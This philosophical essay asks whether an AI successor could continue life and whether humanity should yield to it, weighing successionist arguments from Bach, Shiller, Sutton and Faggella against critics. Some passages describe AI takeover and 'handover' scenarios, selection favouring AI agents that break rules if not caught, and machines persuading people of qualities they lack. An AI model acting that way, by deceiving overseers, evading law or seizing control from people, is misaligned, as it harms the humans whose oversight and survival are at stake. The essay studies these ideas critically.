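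## Why do others see a machine successor as a break?

Every known organism came from earlier organisms, in a chain of reproduction that goes back nearly four billion years. Engineers build machines, and people who think a machine successor would break with life often start from that difference. Others object that such machines would not make themselves, that they would feel nothing, or that humanity would be gone.

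### Species as historical individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974 that a species is an individual, like a person or a nation, rather than a class of similar things. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in "A Matter of Individuality" (1978). Gold is a class, so any atom with 79 protons belongs to it, wherever it formed. A tiger cub belongs to its species because tigers produced it. An animal exactly like a tiger that evolved on another planet, or on Earth long after the last tiger had died, would belong to a different species.

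On this view, a machine can't continue humanity just by resembling it. A robot that joked and grieved exactly like a person would not be human, just as the tiger-like animal from the other planet is not a tiger. A creature with gills and no sense of humour would belong to the human lineage if its ancestors were human. The same reasoning applies to life on Earth as a whole, since all known organisms seem to share a common ancestor and so form one branching lineage.

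Hull's view leaves open what counts as a link in the chain. The philosopher James Griesemer requires material overlap, meaning that an offspring has to start out as part of its parent. A strawberry plant, for example, sends out a runner that takes root and becomes a second plant. A photocopier puts the words of a letter on paper that was never part of the letter, so Griesemer counts this as copying, not reproduction. The overlap can be slight. A human egg weighs roughly a millionth of a gram, and a newborn weighs about three billion times as much. But a robot doesn't start out as part of anyone's body, so it wouldn't meet Griesemer's requirement.

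Viruses make this requirement of material overlap look too strict. HIV carries its genes as RNA. Inside a cell, one of the virus's enzymes copies the RNA into DNA and breaks down the RNA as it goes. The cell later makes new RNA from the DNA, so the genes of a new virus need not contain any material from the old one's. Yet virologists still draw family trees of HIV. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), does not require material overlap. He calls viruses scaffolded reproducers because they depend on outside machinery to reproduce. Robots could reproduce this way too, with a factory as the scaffold.

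But HIV descends from HIV because the cell copies the virus's sequence. If a factory built a second robot from the first one's plans, the first might count as its parent, but nobody would have made the first robot by copying a human. Viruses are also an awkward model for the continuation of life. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, counts bacteria as alive but not viruses, because viruses are inert outside cells and can't process energy themselves.

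Mitochondria arose from a merger of two microbes, which shows that branches of the tree of life can join as well as split. But both microbes were already on the tree, whereas an AI would join from outside. A human–AI lineage would belong to the tree only through its human partner.

Synthetic biology offers a better reply to Griesemer. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States built a bacterial genome of about a million letters from a sequence stored in a computer, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell and its descendants made the proteins that the new genome specified. The team named the result after the species whose sequence they had copied rather than the one that supplied the cell, so they evidently accepted that ancestry could pass through a computer file.

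Descent may not need shared matter, but something still has to pass from parent to offspring. People mainly pass on culture to today's AI. Hull later treated scientific theories as historical individuals too, so a machine trained on human writing could belong to a lineage of that sort. It would be part of a tradition, as a translation of Homer is, but not part of a species. How much this matters is a separate question, since even the contagious dog tumour has an unbroken line of biological descent.

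### Organisms make themselves

A machine with no ancestors could still be the same kind of thing as an organism. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that self-production, or autopoiesis, sets organisms apart. A system is autopoietic if its processes keep making the parts that carry them out, along with a boundary that holds those parts together.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) illustrates this with a cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in a regulated fluid. The cell regulates the fluid by controlling what crosses its membrane, which is itself made of those fats and proteins. If any part of this circle fails for long, the cell dies. A computer doesn't produce itself in this way. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*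 (2025), contrasts cells with a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars but doesn't produce itself either.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this gives organisms a stake in their own future. An organism is always wearing out, and Seth quotes Jonas as saying that it must keep going "because to be going is its very existence". Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because a cell is free of any particular atoms but must keep replacing the ones it loses. Evan Thompson, a philosopher who develops these ideas in *Mind in Life* (2007), adds that an organism's needs give meaning to its surroundings. Sugar, for example, is food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that can live on it.

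Jaeger concludes that nothing can matter to an algorithm. Nobody gave a bacterium its first goal, which is to stay alive, but an algorithm's goals come from people, even if indirectly through training data. An algorithm also uses no energy to keep itself in existence. People can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

The point about storage also applies to some living things. Botanists have grown a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old, and the seed's long storage doesn't show that a date palm has no stake in living. As for goals, nobody told the bacterium to survive, but natural selection shaped it to do so, and the bacterium didn't choose that goal. If selection among robots favoured those that protected themselves, it is hard to see why that goal would be any less their own.

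Self-production is a more serious obstacle, but perhaps only for present machines. Maturana and Varela called organisms "autopoietic machines", and one of their first papers on the subject, written with Ricardo Uribe in 1974, included a simple computer simulation of self-production. Jaeger uses the word "machine" in a technical sense, for a mechanism whose purpose comes from an outside agent. By that definition, a robot that acquired purposes of its own would no longer be a machine. This follows from the choice of definition and isn't evidence about what engineers can build.

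Jaeger's more substantial argument is that computers separate software from hardware, while cells have no such separation. DNA holds the instructions for the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after folding in fluid that the cell regulates. A computer program has no comparable part in making the chip it runs on. Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production, but he agrees with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that such a simulation must be incomplete. It would also run on chips that somebody else had made.

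Jaeger thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals before it could be a true agent. Engineers would need an architecture that could have such goals, a way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and much more flexible materials than they have now. He doubts this will happen soon, if ever, and thinks it is more likely to happen in a biology laboratory. He also argues that AI can't reach general intelligence without this kind of agency. That claim looks much less secure now that AI is far more capable than when he wrote in 2023, but a machine could be very clever without making its own hardware.

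Hossaini worries that machines could acquire biological agency. He defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce and capture energy to maintain itself. Such a system need not be intelligent. In a 1998 experiment, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini suggests that a machine like that could spread as harmfully as zebra mussels if it could also make its own replacements. He wants engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings. These standards would be unnecessary if machines were by nature incapable of agency.

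A fully automated economy would be an intermediate case. Suppose robots mined the ore, made the chips and ran the power stations, all controlled by programs running on those chips. No single robot would make itself, but the economy as a whole would, and its programs would help to produce their own hardware, roughly as a cell's genes do. Seth could object that this self-production doesn't go deep enough, because in an animal every living cell also maintains itself. But a cell's molecules don't make themselves, so self-production stops at some level even in organisms. It is unclear why it must reach the level of a cell and not just that of an economy.

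### A future without experience

A machine economy could make itself without anything in it being conscious. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. If he is right, ordinary computers could run the Earth's mines and telescopes for a billion years without experiencing anything. By Bach's own standard, which includes awareness, that would be a failure.

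Seth mainly argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware carries it out. He doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by drifting through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some of the electrical pulses that neurons use as signals may also protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

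Seth also argues from energy use. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any computer it runs on, but keeping its 1s and 0s free of errors takes constant correction, which uses energy. Brains use very little energy, so he infers that if they compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", or inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

Some claim that machines could outlast organisms by copying their software without drift. If consciousness needs mortal computation, the machines best able to preserve themselves this way are the least likely to be conscious, and a conscious machine would lose much of its advantage over an animal.

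Seth also offers a positive account of why life should matter. In his view, the brain constantly predicts the signals that reach it and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these signals come from inside the body, such as those about blood pressure, and the brain predicts them mainly to control them. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad while the sight of a table mostly doesn't. He concludes that conscious experience arises from the process of staying alive, which goes on in every cell. He links the cell's chemistry to the brain's predictions through the free energy principle, a theory that describes both as ways for an organism to stay within the narrow range of states in which it survives. He acknowledges that the theory's larger claims are controversial.

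He thinks a conscious AI would have to be alive, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds, and he does not conclude that conscious machines are impossible. He also says that his whole case may be wrong.

Functionalists usually reply with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes, and at the end she still says that she enjoys the smell of coffee. It would be strange if her experience had faded while she went on describing it, and stranger still if it had vanished with one particular neuron. So it seems that the chips must support experience too.

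The philosopher Ned Block objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. If the material does matter, her experience would change during the operation, and she might not notice. Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao question whether chips could match living neurons so exactly. These replies are reasonable, but they don't rule out that a rough match would be good enough.

The two sides also disagree about simulation. Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both examples are correct, but which one is relevant depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic. That is the point in dispute, so neither example helps much.

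Other critics accept that bodies may matter to consciousness but doubt that it is limited to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Some theories, such as integrated information theory, fit neither side. As Seth notes, that theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, so ordinary AI is unlikely to be conscious under it, but life has no special role.

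Bach is close to the functionalists. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he says that consciousness is a law, in that it follows if you arrange information-processing matter in a particular way, and that it has no identity of its own. He thinks his consciousness works the same way as Fridman's but experiences a different story with different desires. In an interview for Intel he describes his self as "an emergent pattern" and not a physical thing.

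Seth could agree that consciousness follows a law. Magnets attract iron by law, but that doesn't make a wooden bar a magnet. Similarly, calling consciousness lawlike doesn't settle which arrangements of matter the law covers, which is what Bach and Seth disagree about.

Bach's claim that consciousness has no identity would make continuation too easy. If my consciousness and yours differ only in the story, then a conscious machine could carry on human consciousness, but so could a whale or a conscious being in another galaxy, and nothing would connect the machine to humanity in particular.

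### Extinction with and without successors

Even a conscious, self-producing machine might exist only after the last human had died. In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes several meanings of "human extinction". In terminal extinction, humanity disappears for good, whether or not anything replaces it. In final extinction, humanity disappears for good and leaves no successors. In phyletic extinction, humanity evolves into another species. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something essential, such as consciousness.

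If a machine took over and every human died, humanity's extinction would be terminal. Bach's argument implies that it would not be final, because the machine would be a successor. Someone who accepts Seth's view might call it normative extinction if the machine were an ordinary computer. Someone who cares about humans themselves may find terminal extinction bad enough, whatever comes afterwards.

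Successionism is the view that AI may rightly take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word draws attention to only one of the futures that would end the human species. Successionists would build autonomous AI from scratch and let it displace people, much as an invasive species displaces the natives of an island. According to Torres, many others in Silicon Valley reject this but still want posthumans to take over. They want the posthumans to be "transformed versions" of people, who would enhance their bodies, merge with machines or upload their minds.

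Torres's examples include the heads of two leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that people must merge with machines to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that AI might make radical changes to human biology possible, and that digital minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he says this carries risks. In these statements, neither man calls for humanity to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that it should.

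The charge therefore rests on a prediction. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, in which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, from a replacement view, in which posthumans take humanity's place. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources they consume. The way people treat chimpanzees gives this fear some support. But people also protect some animals that are no use to them, and posthumans might have ordinary humans among their parents and friends. Replacement is a real danger of enhancement and uploading, as Torres argues, but it isn't inevitable.

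### How a palaeontologist would record each case

Enhanced humans, uploads and separately built AI would be connected to earlier people in very different ways. Suppose parents alter their children's genes a little in each generation until, after many centuries, their descendants could not have children with people alive today. Every child still has human ancestors, so even Griesemer would find no break. This is pseudoextinction, or what Torres calls phyletic extinction. If the changes affected immunity and memory but not bones, a palaeontologist might not notice them.

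If only some people enhanced their children, the human lineage could branch. Ordinary humans might then live alongside the new species for thousands of years before dying out. That would be a true extinction of *Homo sapiens*, even though it had left a daughter species.

Uploading is harder to classify. An upload made by scanning a brain would be more closely tied to a human being than a robot designed from scratch, because it would be copied from a particular person. It would be a little like the bacterial genome that the Venter team built from a computer file, though a scan would copy what the person had learned as well as what she had inherited. Griesemer would not call it reproduction, because no part of her body grows into the upload. If Seth is right, a person who hoped to survive by uploading herself to an ordinary computer would leave behind an unconscious program that talked as she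 did.

Bach expects much less copying. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people wouldn't need to upload their knowledge, because the larger system would already have it. The system would mostly take on a person's "aesthetics", meaning her way of looking at the world, which he thinks it could measure by observing or interacting with her. But a separately built AI could do the same with anyone it had observed or interacted with for long enough. On this account, there may be little difference between a person who has joined a machine and a machine that has learned her way of looking at the world.

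A palaeontologist would have trouble telling the last two cases apart. If everyone uploaded and no more children were born, human bones would stop at some layer of rock, and the layers above would contain the remains of computers. The rocks could look the same if a separately built AI had replaced humanity. Both cases would count as extinctions because the chain of parents and children would have ended. The table assumes that enhanced humans keep living bodies and that uploads and AI run on ordinary computers.

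| Case | Chain of parents and children | Conscious, if Seth is right | What happens to *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's descendants gradually become enhanced | Continues | Yes | Pseudoextinction |
| An enhanced branch splits off and ordinary humans die out | Continues in the branch | Yes | Extinction, with a daughter species |
| Everyone uploads | Ends | No | Extinction |
| Separately built AI replaces humanity | Ends | No | Extinction |
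| Separately built AI leads, but humans survive | Continues among humans | Only the humans | Survival |

Fossils could also mislead a palaeontologist about enhancement. A layer of rock often mixes remains from thousands of years, so if people redesigned their skeletons within 300 years, the intermediate forms might be impossible to pick out. It would then look as if one species had died out and an unrelated one had replaced it, even though each generation had raised the next.

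## If a successor did continue life, should humanity give way to it?

Even if a machine made its own replacements, was conscious and, by general agreement, continued life on Earth, Bach's conclusion would depend on his unstated principle that continuing life is good enough to outweigh what people would lose. Continuing life does not always outweigh human interests, because doctors are right to kill the malaria parasite even though it descends from the first cells as directly as any human does.

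### Fittest and best

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a longtime defender of Darwin, addressed this problem in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries thought people should let the struggle for existence continue because it had produced humanity. Huxley replied that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to present conditions. He said that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, its fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also pointed out that a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

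People still make the inference that Huxley rejected. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis claims that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and is a step towards something greater. But the fact that humans can mine silicon doesn't show that they evolved to do it, just as noses can hold up glasses but didn't evolve for that purpose. Even if humans had evolved to mine silicon, they could still ask whether to go along with it.

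In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humans hand control of technology to a society of digital life forms. They try to derive a goal from what life is. Like Bach, they start from the tendency of everything towards disorder, and they describe life as a stable state that uses energy to repair and copy itself. They suggest that life's universal goal is the "survival of information", meaning information that remains in use and not just in storage. They admit that this does not follow from their account of life, but they adopt the goal because they see no other promising candidate and because whoever controls powerful technology needs a shared goal to avoid destructive conflict.

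Avoiding war is a good reason to have some shared goal, but people can agree to avoid war without first agreeing that they exist to preserve information. The lack of other candidates matters only if all life must have a single goal, and an oak and a mosquito may well not share one.

Anyone who wants evolution to continue should also ask what it would produce. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that corporate and military competition will favour selfish AI agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other firms will copy it even if nobody wants lawless AI. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so selection could quickly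 override what the designers intended.

One of his headings is "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", and this is as true of machines as of animals. Trees in a forest put much of their growth into tall trunks only because their neighbours do. If they all stayed short, they would get the same light for less wood. Suppose conscious AIs worked slightly faster when they were afraid of deletion. Customers would choose the frightened ones, developers would make more of them, and eventually most machines might live in fear. Competition could therefore produce a successor that was bad for its own members. A group of AIs might avoid this through a binding agreement, but the better outcome would then be due to the agreement rather than to evolution.

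### The longest game

Bach's standard of the longest game is often sound advice, as his example of the tumour shows, but it gives strange results as a moral standard. A tyranny that planned carefully and lasted a thousand years would have played a longer game than a democracy that fell after fifty.

Duration doesn't favour intelligence either. Microbes have lived on Earth for more than three and a half billion years, over 10,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Bach could fairly answer that microbes don't plan and can't leave when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in the very distant future, whereas machines might. But if the choice were between bacteria for three billion years and conscious machines for two billion, duration alone would favour the bacteria. Bach, who wants the future to be interesting, would presumably choose the machines.

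Complexity is the most obvious candidate among the other things Bach values, but it is hard to define so that more of it is better. One common measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. English is predictable enough that a good program might need only about one bit per letter, so a 3,000-letter page of *Hamlet* would take roughly 3,000 bits. A page of 3,000 random letters would take about 14,000, because no letter helps predict the next. The random page is therefore more than four times as complex as the page of *Hamlet* by this measure. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that anyone whose mathematics ranks a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix highest should be extremely sceptical of it.

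Bach's wish for an interesting future rules out gibberish, but a period can be terrible to live through and still interest historians, as the fourteenth century does with its Black Death. Awareness is a better standard, since it is plausible that only aware beings can have good or bad lives. But humans are already aware, so this standard gives their lives weight too.

### What oxygen did to the microbes

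When he takes his wider view, Bach compares resistance to AI to fungi objecting to photosynthesis, but the comparison gets the biology wrong. Microbes were releasing oxygen by photosynthesis long before plants existed, and oxygen began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Fungi probably appeared much later. Most of them need oxygen, and they feed on material that photosynthesis has made, so they would have had little reason to object to it.

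The rise in oxygen harmed anaerobic microbes, which live without oxygen and are often poisoned by it. Before that, they had most of the planet to themselves. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils, but many survived where oxygen doesn't reach, such as in mud and later in the guts of cows. The corrected comparison therefore suggests that a successor might leave humans alive in a few places it didn't want, and the greater complexity of the new arrangement might not comfort them.

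Bach can point out that without oxygen there would be no whales or people, and that the world is better for having them. That may be true, but animals appeared well over a billion years after the oxygen did, so anyone judging the change by these benefits would have had to wait that long to see them. Those of us who judge it now are also all descended from organisms that survived it.

More importantly, as far as anyone knows, microbes can't suffer, make plans or love their offspring, so the rise of oxygen wasn't a moral wrong to them. The same change would be appalling if it happened to beings who can do these things. Humans would also be making their own successor, whereas no anaerobic microbe decided to fill the air with oxygen, so humans can ask beforehand whether they want to live with it.

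### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) starts from the premise that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose. If those beings would have better lives than humans, he argues, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. This argument for replacement hardly depends on whether the successors would continue life.

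Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion people, each with a well-being of 6 on some scale, or ten billion artificial beings, each with a well-being of 9. Suppose also that each member of the last human generation loses 2 points from having no children. Replacing humanity would lose 20 billion points once and gain 30 billion in every later generation. If only total well-being matters, the case for giving way is overwhelming.

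Critics can deny that such sums are all that matter. On one view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and artificial beings who never exist don't miss anything. But this view makes it hard to explain why we should protect the climate for people in the distant future, as most people think we should. Today's policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people will be alive in 300 years. If we ruined the climate, those people could not complain that they would otherwise have been better off, because they would otherwise not have existed.

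An objection with fewer drawbacks concerns resources. Shiller's argument requires humans and artificial beings to compete for the same planet, but machines are much better suited to space than people are. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation could leave the Earth to humans and still collect almost all of that light. It might not do so, but the possibility makes it much harder to argue that humans ought to disappear for its sake. The same LessWrong commenter, who is open to some kinds of succession, would happily replace many poorer forests with an improved one, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value.

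### Conditions on a successor

Other writers would accept a successor only if it had the right qualities. In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked which machines it would be good to hand the future to, even if they didn't want what we want. He noted that many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and he thought this came from comparing them with children. He argued that it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some distorted version of profit, and it is not obvious that this would be worth anything.

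Successionists often compare AI successors to children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay by Jan Kulveit, quotes both Moravec and Sutton making this comparison. It supports their case less than they think. Parents let their children become independent, but children don't normally need their parents to die or leave home in order to thrive. Parents also try to raise children who will behave decently, as Patel told Sutton. He said we might similarly try to make AI honest and ready to refuse harmful requests, even without agreeing on all of morality. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but parents teach their children values without needing universal ones.

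Daniel Faggella says a "worthy successor" should be so capable and morally valuable that you would rather have it in charge than humanity. He held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. Sigal Samuel's Vox article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him.

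Shapiro (2026), a former believer in succession, objects in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella's view requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who is entitled to decide that. The question is a reasonable response to contempt for "dumb apes", Faggella's phrase as quoted by Kulveit. But it doesn't answer Shiller, whose argument requires only that other beings would have better lives.

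Setting conditions for a worthy successor also makes the moral claim depend on tests that nobody has. If the successor must be conscious, as Bach also thinks, someone has to check whether a machine that talks about its feelings has any. Kulveit warns against confusing an AI's progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some people have already formed attachments to chatbots and argued for their rights, and more capable systems will be more persuasive whether or not they deserve those rights more. A machine might therefore convince people that it has every quality on Faggella's list when it has none of them.

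Delaying a handover would help. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would use up a millionth of it. If the delay raised the chance of a good successor by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be at least a hundred times the loss. The calculation changes if civilisation is about to lose the means to build AI, as Bach fears. Kulveit thinks that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that a decision to hand over after that would be very different from a handover driven by competition.

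### Taking humanity's side

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, once accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The charge depends on an analogy with racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that analogy in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture first published in 2006, after his death. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. People who favour humans because humans matter to them therefore aren't making a mistake about humanity's rank in the universe. Samuel gives the successionists much the same answer, that humans are valuable to humans.

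Williams imagined aliens who come to Earth, govern it fairly and wisely, and conclude that it would be better to remove humans as they are. Some humans might accept the aliens' reasoning and help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask these people would be "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on animals, replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone with doubts. He has a point, because loyalty does not justify everything, and it would not justify torturing conscious machines for fun. But it can justify a limited preference. A mother can feed her own child first without claiming that other children are worth less, though she may not steal their food. People can prefer humanity's survival in the same way and still treat machines well.

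Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about humanity's survival that doesn't depend on siding with our own species. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks the reader to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. In another version, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler argues that many people would lose heart in what they were doing, even though their own lives would not be cut short. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take fifty years. He concludes that much of what we value depends on people existing after us.

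Scheffler's argument is harder to apply to a machine successor. A cancer researcher would still lose her reason to go on, because machines don't get cancer. A mathematician might be content if machines finished her proof, but a folk musician might not be if nobody was left to dance. The argument therefore allows that a successor could inherit some human projects, but it doesn't allow us to assume that any intelligent successor would be good enough.

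He also argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for another girl, however clever or impressive she was. Someone who loves humanity in this way needn't believe that humans are the best possible beings. It is hard to say how much this attachment should count against the interests of others. It seems strong enough to justify refusing a modest improvement, but it is less clear that it could justify refusing an enormous one.

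### Killing, ruling and consent

People now alive have claims that don't depend on this philosophy. Most moral views forbid a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. If that is right, killing eight billion people to make room for happier machines is wrong even if Shiller's arithmetic is correct. In Shiller's own version, people now alive lose little, so the replacement would presumably have to be gentler, with people ceasing to have children, for example.

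But a gentle extinction would need nearly everyone's cooperation. If 99 per cent of people freely chose to have no children, the other 1 per cent would still number about 80 million, more than enough to keep humanity going. For humanity to die out, someone would have to sterilise them, kill them or deceive them. Kulveit similarly writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery.

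He adds that humans today have no right to end humanity on behalf of everyone who might live later, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors is weak, since many of them would also have wanted us to keep their kings and religions. The appeal to later generations is stronger, although philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can be wronged. Either way, a mistaken decision to end humanity could not be reversed.

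A successor could also take control without killing anyone. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry call this "handover" and regard it as one of the better outcomes. A developer at a leading AI company told her it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She discusses an essay by the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, and what democracy would mean afterwards.

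Sutton responds to worries of this kind by saying that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That is true, but people with too little say over their lives have a reason to want more. Having little power is also different from having none, with no way for anyone to regain it. Voters can remove a bad government, at least in some countries.

A referendum wouldn't solve the problem of consent, because a majority can't consent to something so permanent on behalf of the minority or children not yet born. If the handover were reversible, consent would be much easier to give because people could change their minds, but the AI would then be more like a very powerful civil servant than a successor.

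### Motives on both sides

Kulveit mainly explains why successionism spreads, regardless of whether it is true. People who build AI generally know the argument that it might end in disaster, which is uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good. A story in which humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable relieves this discomfort and lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, and he hopes that understanding their appeal will help people resist them. On Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Samuel discussed another source of the appeal, old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

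Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows that successionism is false. A commenter on Kulveit's essay complained that it analysed opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit partly agreed, saying he could have used several different examples. People also find it comforting to believe that humanity is irreplaceable.

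In the appendix to his essay, Kulveit points out that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable. They then write as if they had defended the much stronger claim that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it will be good. Bach's argument has this gap, because he would admire a conscious successor but expects a stupid AI to come first.

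It can be hard to tell which claim a person is making. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. But the Russian news report *Тайное общество. Маск рассказал о сторонниках исчезновения человечества*, from AiF, describes an interview in which Musk rejected the view that human extinction would be good and called a universe with humans more interesting. The metaphor doesn't settle which view he holds, since a computer normally keeps its bootloader and uses it at every start.

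The label "successionist" is also disputed. The statistician Olle Häggström and Samuel both wrote about successionists in 2026. Under Samuel's definition, which Torres quotes, successionists also think it is wrong to align AI with human values. Someone who wants an aligned AI to rule would therefore not be a successionist, although humans would lose control in either case.

### Inevitability

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable, in an interview from September 2025:

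1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes from a four-step argument that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. Patel accepted all four steps. Sutton called them "clear and sure to happen", but the conclusion can be doubtful even if each step is likely. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 per cent.

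Recent progress makes the second and third steps look fairly strong. The first is true but may not matter as much as Sutton thinks, because countries can restrain a technology without a world government. In 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was an easier case, since substitutes were available and less money was at stake. But the most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, which gives governments something to control.

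The fourth step is the weakest. Humans dominate tigers largely because humans are more intelligent, and Yamakawa and Matsuo use this kind of example to argue that the less intelligent can't stay in charge for long. Among humans, though, the most intelligent people rarely run the country. The gap between a superintelligent system and humans might be more like the gap between humans and tigers, but how the system used its advantage would also depend on its goals. Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that humans would die out. Sutton's conclusion leaves room for enhanced humans, who might still have human children.

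Shapiro doubts that humanity's replacement is inevitable. People want to survive, he argues, so no investor would fund it. Hendrycks's account suggests that this offers little protection, because humanity could be replaced without any firm funding the whole process, if each firm handed one more decision to an AI because its competitors had done so. Shapiro concedes that humanity might lose its place gradually in this way, though he isn't convinced that it will.

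Even if Sutton is right that succession is certain, it doesn't follow that succession is good or that people should give way to it. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make death good or mean that a doctor should stop treating a child with pneumonia. People may still be able to influence when succession comes, what kind of successor it brings and how that successor treats them. Sutton told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad and that we should try to make the future good. Patel compared the choice to Russia before the revolution, when someone who wanted change would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting it.

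Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that the machines might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. These positions are hard to reconcile, because people who may refuse a change may also resist it if someone tries to force it on them.

Events in 2026 count against assuming either that the outcome is inevitable or that restraint will be easy. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. This shows that a company can stop in the middle of a race, at least for a while. In the same month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called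 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. It also reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, but urged the industry to question whether it was inevitable and said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.
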